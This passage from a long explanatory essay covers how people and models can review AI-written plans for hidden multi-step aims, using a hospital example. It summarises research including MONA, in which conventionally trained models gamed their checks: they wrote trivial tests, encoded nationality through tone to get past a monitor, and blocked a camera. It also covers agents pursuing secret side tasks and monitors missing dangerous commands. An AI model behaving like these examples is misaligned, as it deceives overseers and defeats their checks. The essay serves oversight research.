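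Reviewers first spent up to two hours reading alone. Some teams received only a general description of the kinds of fault to look for, and others shared a detailed checklist. In the remaining teams, one reviewer looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions and the third for missing or ambiguous functions, each with a set procedure. Each team then met to compile its findings.

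| Participants and document | General description | Shared checklist | Separate responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

The percentages are the average share of known faults that a team found. Teams with separate responsibilities found the most in every row, even though Porter and Votta estimated that the three roles covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. Across both documents, teams of professionals found 38% with separate responsibilities and 21% with the other methods. Teams still missed most of the faults.

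The professionals' figures come from just four inspections per method. Teams that used separate responsibilities in their first inspection also had to use them in the second, so these teams may have been better to begin with. They also had more detailed procedures than the other teams, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the procedures from the effect of dividing the responsibilities.

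Meetings did not increase the number of faults recorded. In meetings, professionals found 5.0% of the known faults for the first time but failed to record 6.7% that someone had already found alone. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers may have forgotten a fault or let others talk them out of it. This is another reason for the hospital to collect its judges' verdicts separately.

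Later studies of a related method have had mixed results. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads the same document in a different role, such as user, designer or tester. In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell tested whether these reviewers find different defects. The results suggest that several perspectives may not cover more defects than the same amount of reading from one perspective. In another experiment, 59 students inspecting software designs found 69% of the defects with perspectives and 70% with a checklist. But 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom did better with perspectives. Giving reviewers different roles may not be enough to uncover more defects if they all look for the same things.

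### Hazards between components

Safety engineers have long known that a system can fail even when all its parts work as designed. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, cites NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as contact with the ground, so it switched off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Separate inspections of the legs and the software could easily have missed this problem, because it came from how the software handled a normal signal from the legs.

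Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with the losses that people want to prevent and not with individual components. Analysts map who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous in any of these ways:

- The controller does not take the action when it is needed.
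- The controller takes the action when it is unsafe.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or continues too long.

The analysts then look for situations that could lead to each dangerous action. For the hospital, one loss might be that doctors cannot open patients' records and so cannot treat them. The map would show that after step 11 the software supplier can cut off rotas, purchasing and records at once, an obvious danger even if no step mentions it. The analysts would not have to guess in advance which three steps belong together, but they would have to include the supplier on the map.

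Leveson and her colleagues report that STPA finds the hazards that older methods find and also finds others, especially ones involving software and interactions between parts that are working correctly. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check the results against, and skilled analysts may find more hazards whatever method they use.

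### Evaluators for each consequence

The inspection studies and STPA both suggest assigning some evaluators to consequences instead of steps. The hospital could have four such evaluators, each reading the whole plan with one question in mind, as judges who represent affected parties do. The control evaluator would ask who can make or block decisions afterwards, and the money evaluator would ask what the hospital has committed to pay. The reversibility evaluator would ask what the hospital could no longer undo, and the evaluator for affected groups would ask who would be worse off.

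Each evaluator should keep a running record, because a small change in one step may matter only when added to earlier ones. The reversibility evaluator's record might look like this:

| Point in the plan | Functions that do not depend on the software |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Rotas, purchasing, patient records |
| After step 3 | Purchasing, patient records |
| After step 7 | Patient records |
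| After step 11 | None of the three |

No row would be alarming on its own. The evaluator would also have read step 5, and could add that the hospital has agreed not to buy similar software elsewhere for ten years. That agreement makes the dependence much worse, and a judge who read only steps 3, 7 and 11 would not know about it.

This method takes a moderate amount of reading. Four evaluators who each read all twelve steps of a plan make 48 readings, compared with 660 for judges who read every group of three steps. For a plan of a hundred steps, the evaluators make 400 readings and the judges make 485,100. The evaluators also need no extra reading to find aims that involve four or more steps.

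An evaluator can still lose track of the plan or overlook a change, as most of Porter and Votta's reviewers did. The list of consequences may also be incomplete, so the hospital should have someone else read the whole plan without an assigned topic. Before reading the proposer's summary, this person could describe what the hospital would be like after the plan and who would have gained or lost power, money or options.

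Judges of single steps remain useful because someone reading a long plan from start to finish may skim the clause on exclusivity. If a plan is too long for one person to read, whoever assesses the whole plan would have to rely on the judges' notes. Those notes should record every lasting change, however minor it seems, so that small changes are not left out as they were from the summaries of novels.

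### Removing the reward for multi-step schemes

These remedies all depend on someone noticing how the steps fit together. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead try to train AI agents to have no reason to plan such combinations. Their method, from Google DeepMind, addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. A distributed aim fits this description if the proposer pursues it because it earns reward in training.

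In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours actions that lead to a high total reward over time. If rᵢ is the reward for step i and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

An action can therefore be worthwhile only because it prepares a later one. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, replaces this sum with

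rᵢ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is an overseer's approval of the step, based on how useful the overseer expects it to be for the rest of the task. The overseer decides without seeing the step's actual results. The agent can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they would. It gains nothing from preparing a scheme that the overseer doesn't understand, because later rewards do not count towards the current step.

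### Tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. An overseer scored the tests for correctness but ignored how thoroughly they covered the task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

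In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only its rewrite. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. Each rewrite looked acceptable to the monitor. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA did not use nationality and did about as well as possible without it.

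The last setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in, for twice the reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped. *MONA three month later*, an update by the same team, reports that MONA also made an agent that started out with this trick unlearn it in the same setting.

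The overseer's approval has to be a prediction. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions a fixed copy of the model later made, the hidden signals came back, because a rewrite that conveyed nationality led to better decisions and so earned more approval. Asking a very accurate forecaster carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without telling the overseer why.

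### Costs and later results

An agent trained with MONA may miss good strategies that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still improve on human performance in some cases. If training is perfect and the approval for each step equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after it, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

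MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step, such as a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge well. Letting the agent plan a few steps ahead usually improves its performance but also makes multi-step hacks more likely. In the grid, agents with the shortest planning horizons needed fairly accurate approval to complete the task, while those with the longest learned to block the camera.

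Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested an imperfect overseer. In the original team's published data for a neural-network agent in the grid, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a simple model trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails also has few chances to hack, so the results are weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe.

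In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. That advice looks weaker now. Rogero reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways, although the evidence is mixed on whether they hack more often.

A hospital could not apply MONA to a plan it has already received, because MONA changes how developers train the planner. Under MONA, a twelve-step plan written in one answer counts as a single step, so the planner could still learn to hide a scheme inside it. For MONA to help, the planner would have to propose one step at a time during training, and an overseer would have to judge each step before the planner proposed the next. The planner would then gain nothing from proposing step 3 to prepare for steps 7 and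 11, unless the overseer approved of that purpose.

Even with MONA, the hospital could become dependent on the software by accident. Each of the three steps saves time, so an overseer might approve each one for that reason alone. MONA removes the planner's incentive to arrange the combination, but someone still has to check the combined effect of the approved steps.

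## People and language models as reviewers of AI-written plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the hospital director's task. In it, 248 people worked with a language model on six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a flight and arranging a television repair. For each task the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan in numbered steps, and software then carried out the steps in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws.

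### Plans that look fine

The participants were in four groups of about 60. One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Another could check and correct each action before the software carried it out. A third could do both, and the last could only watch. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result. These are the answers of the people who could only watch, for the three flawed plans:

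| Task | How often the plan worked anyway | People who distrusted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 11% |
| Credit card payment | 78% | 21% |
| Television repair | 44% | 10% |

He and colleagues count trust in any of these plans as a mistake. That is a little harsh for the credit card payment, since the plan usually worked. The currency exchange is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so it always left out one of the transactions. A tutorial had explained this rule, but only about one person in nine distrusted the plan before seeing the result. Afterward, 48% of the same group did. A missing transaction is apparently much easier to notice than a badly divided step. The hospital's director can't wait for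 the result, because the contract in step 5 would already be running by then.

Letting people change the plans didn't help much. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 edited at least one plan. Their edits fixed the currency exchange for 10% to 13% of them, but lowered the average quality of the good plans from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. When people could edit the plan for setting an alarm but not check the actions, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%. Checking actions clearly helped with one task, a trip to Japan, where the software often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate for that task rose from 6% to 23%.

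Across all six tasks, the software succeeded 54% of the time when people only watched and 56% when they could do everything. In all four groups, people were right about whether to trust the plan about half the time. Involvement increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence. One participant left most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

He and colleagues suggest that the plans' tidy, logical structure misled people. The participants also had no particular question to answer about each step. They saw the steps and some editing buttons, much as a director does when a system displays its full plan and asks for approval. The experiment is therefore better evidence about that arrangement than about factored evaluation, in which each judge gets a specific question.

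Even when the plan had the top quality rating, the software carried it out wrongly in 235 of 717 cases. A director who has approved the hospital's plan would still need to read the contract before signing it.

### Approving an agent's steps

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. When the agent presented a whole plan, however, users rejected it 39% of the time.

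Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission request partway through each tester's programming session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain why the rate was lower later in a session.

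The 39% figure suggests that people read a plan more critically than a single command. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they would catch. Plans also give the reviewer more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how different products ask for approval and finds that requests to run a single command are the most common kind and show the least information.

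Such requests may not show the user what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

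*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. It proposes that approval requests show whether the user could undo the action. That would distinguish step 5 from most of the plan, because the hospital can reverse a rota change next week but can't leave the contract for ten years. The study also notes that agents normally try another way after a refusal. If the director rejects the exclusivity clause without giving a reason, the planner might replace it with a large cancellation fee, which would bind the hospital almost as tightly.

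Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews with 12 people about their everyday use of AI. The participants could describe checking less carefully, but might not recognise it while it was happening. Asking reviewers whether they read a plan properly is therefore a poor safeguard.

People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. This works well for mistakes that are visible while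 the agent is working, but less well for actions whose effects never appear in the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* treats such actions as a separate problem from reviewing the code.

Reviewers also have more and more material to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was nearly five hours, according to The Decoder. METR's November 2026 report gives estimates of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Even if checking took only a tenth as long as doing the work, a reviewer would need almost three hours to check a 27-hour task.

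### Help that people can check

Reviewers need help with so much material, and the kind of help matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Members of the public judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI assistant did the same job by splitting each sentence into separate claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict.

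The assistant judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its most common verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for one person and 80.6% for a majority vote among people. But on 280 sentences, no more than 62% of the assistant's attempts gave the same verdict, and its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. When people decided these sentences and the assistant decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

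Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the assistant's work on the difficult sentences. Accuracy clearly improved on average only when people saw the search results and quotations without the reasoning or verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and made little difference when it was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached about 85% when the assistant was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the assistant's arguments for both verdicts, as in a short debate, didn't improve accuracy.

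With the quotations, the combined accuracy of people and assistant reached 91.3%. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and individuals working alone were right 82.7% of the time. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

In the hospital example, this suggests showing the judge of step 5 the wording of the contract, but not any opinion from the AI system about whether it is acceptable.

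Where an assistant divides the work also matters. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) is about helping people repair programs written by a language model. Earlier methods mostly divided such programs by fixed rules, such as a set number of lines, or by following examples the researchers had written. The new method learns from records of people's repairs to look for divisions with a high "assistive value", which measures whether people can repair the program and how quickly. A hospital group could in principle do the same with plans by recording which divisions helped reviewers find faults, but it would first need a collection of plans whose faults were already known.

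*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested a revised version of Xu and colleagues' subtask method, which had failed completely at detecting deception. The revision requires the model to explain how each subtask bears on the overall question. In one test, committees of three people reviewed 106 records of AI agents that might have been secretly pursuing a side task. The committees were right about 61% of the time without help and 72% with the subtasks. But Gemini, which wrote the subtasks, was also right 72% of the time on its own, so people may simply have followed it.

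In another test, people had to decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and help made them worse at judging detailed plans that were unsafe. Unaided committees were right about these plans 89.7% of the time, compared with 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% when people instead saw a model's three most likely answers with reasons. Both kinds of help made people better at accepting safe plans. The study didn't establish that people were assigned to the conditions at random, so some of these differences may come from who took part in each.

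The same thing happened across all eight sets of questions. On questions that the model got wrong, unaided committees were right about 36% of the time, and committees with subtasks about 22%. A hospital that uses an AI assistant to help its judges should therefore collect the judges' own verdicts before they see the assistant's output.

Specialists can help without understanding the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes having experts rule out wrong answers in their own fields, then combining these exclusions with any available complete answers to estimate a system's accuracy more precisely. For example, a procurement officer can rule out "no lasting commitments" as a description of step 5 without knowing anything about triage. But the officer's lack of objection to step 2 isn't evidence that step 2 is safe, because the problem there lies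 outside procurement.

### Models as judges of parts

Language models can judge the parts of a large piece of work. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate published AI research. Its rubric is a tree that divides the task into single requirements, called leaves, and a language model marks each leaf separately. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, marking one submission cost about $66, or about $10 in a lighter version of the test called Code-Dev. Hiring an expert would have cost much more and taken longer.

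For every leaf, this judge receives the research paper, the complete rubric and the submission, which is far more information than Ought's judge had. If the submission is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ten. A judge like this could detect the hospital's dependence on the software if the rubric had a leaf such as "The hospital can change software supplier within 90 days", because it would have steps 3, 7 and 11 in front of it when it answered. But if the plan were spread over hundreds of documents, the ranking could leave out one of those steps, since a document about moving purchasing records may not look relevant to a question about suppliers.

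The hospital also has to decide how to combine the marks. If one step out of twelve is unacceptable and the other eleven pass, the average is still 92%. An average may be a sensible measure of how much of a research paper an agent has replicated, but a high average would be a bad reason to sign a ten-year contract when one step is unacceptable.

Claude Code's automatic check is a model that judges one action at a time while the agent works. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic found that also showing it the explanations and the results of earlier commands made it worse at detecting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The judges of the hospital's plan could read each step without the proposer's reasons for it, at least at first.

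In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did a little worse on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, missing 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice that. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A model judge could make the same mistake about step 5, because a director who asks for shorter waits hasn't agreed to an exclusive contract.

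The check raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, if errors are independent, a session with 250 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic therefore lets a session continue after a blocked action, rather than applying the weakest-link rule to the session as a whole. The agent tries a safer approach, and the session goes to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

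Other models write criticism for people to use. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for errors in code, did better than people working alone. But Jain and colleagues note that a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT by itself.

Splitting a question into parts can also make a single model's reasoning easier to check. In 2023 Radhakrishnan and colleagues had models answer subquestions in separate contexts, so that one answer couldn't influence another. They reported that the models' reasoning became more faithful, meaning that it better reflected how the models had reached their answers. Researchers have since applied the idea to supervision. In 2025, for example, Sandoval and Rushing used factored cognition to monitor AI systems that their developers don't trust.

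### Why copies of a model add little

Running many copies of a model judge is inexpensive, but the copies have all learned the same things from the same data. When they read the same step, their answers differ only because a model chooses its words partly at random. Repeating the question therefore removes occasional slips but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

In the study by Jain and colleagues, the assistant was wrong about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and many of these mistakes were consistent. For about 125 of them, more than 62% of its 50 attempts agreed, so disagreement among the attempts was little help in spotting them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 unsafe household tasks that the committee of people got right.

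Models from different companies also share many errors. On the main test questions in that study, Sonnet was wrong 33% of the time and Gemini 35%. Both were wrong on 25% of the questions, compared with the roughly 12% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was 0.41. The researchers chose subjects that are difficult for models, so the figures could be different for easier work.

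A standard formula shows what this does to a panel. If n judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of their scores is about as precise as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r at 0.60, five judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.6. No number of judges can be worth more than 1/r, or about 1.7. Copies of a single model probably have an even higher correlation than two different models. The calculations earlier in which five judges nearly eliminated false rejections would then be far too optimistic.

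Splitting a plan into parts doesn't correct a reviewing model's blind spot, because the same blind spot can affect its review of every part. A model that regards dependence on a supplier as normal will approve step 5 and, for the same reason, steps 3, 7 and 11. As with human judges, giving the model better information would help more than adding copies of it.

Adding people to the panel should help more, since their errors are less like a model's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, accuracy would have risen from about 65% to 78% if someone could always tell whether to believe the committee of people or the model. Nobody has found a good way to tell. The researchers tried 260 combinations of data and methods, and the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the committee or only the model, whichever was more accurate overall.

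A person may also miss what a model misses. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### What the judgments cost

The study by Jain and colleagues allows a rough comparison of cost and reliability. Unaided people made about 25 judgments an hour, and people with quotations made about 15. The costs in the table are based on these speeds, between five and six people per vote, and pay of $15 an hour, the rate in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They don't include the cost of running the models.

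| Who judges the 1,918 sentences | Hours of human work | Pay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person each | 76 | $1,100 | 75.1% |
| A majority of people | 419 | $6,300 | 80.6% |
| The AI assistant | 0 | $0 | 87.7% |
| The assistant, with people deciding the 280 least certain | 61 | $900 | 89.3% |
| The same, with quotations for the people | 104 | $1,600 | 91.3% |

The $900 figure is probably too low, because people may need longer for difficult sentences than the average one. Still, using people only where the assistant was unsure cost much less than having them vote on everything, and gave much better results.

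As with the tree of subquestions, these costs matter little for one important plan but much more when training takes thousands of verdicts. If the model's confidence determines which steps people check, they may miss steps that need checking. A model judge would probably be confident that step 2 shortens waiting times, so nobody would send that step to a person.

### Looking for hidden aims

No published study seems to have planted an embedded goal in a written plan and measured how often reviewers found it. The nearest results come from tests with other kinds of hidden problem:

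| What the reviewer had to notice | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A step with one transaction too many | People watching a plan | 11% distrusted the plan |
| A dangerous command among ordinary ones | Paid testers | 13.6% refused it |
| The same commands | Claude Code's automatic check | 89% blocked |
| An unsafe plan for a household robot | Committees of three people | 89.7% correct |
| A secret side task in an agent's record | One person | 56% correct |
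| The same records | Committees of three people | 61% correct |
| The same records | Sonnet and Gemini | 69% and 72% correct |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. The last three rows include records of agents that did nothing wrong, so they measure how well reviewers distinguished those records from ones with side tasks, rather than how many side tasks they found.

The first four rows concern problems that a reviewer can see in one place, like the exclusivity clause in step 5. The records with secret side tasks are the most similar to an embedded goal, because an agent does its assigned job while also pursuing another aim. But these are records of finished work, and the reviewers knew they were looking for suspicious behaviour, a warning that a director reading a plan doesn't have. None of the tests separates aims visible in one step from aims spread over several, so they don't show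 how often anyone would notice the aim spread over steps 3, 7 and 11. They also provide little evidence about the clinic's uncounted queue, because their reference answers come from what the researchers already knew.

The large gap between the paid testers and the household committees probably has several causes, including how obvious the dangers were. One difference is that the committees had to decide whether each task was safe, while the testers were trying to finish a programming job and weren't asked to judge safety. The hospital can control what it asks its judges, so it can ask what each step would prevent the hospital from doing later instead of whether they approve.
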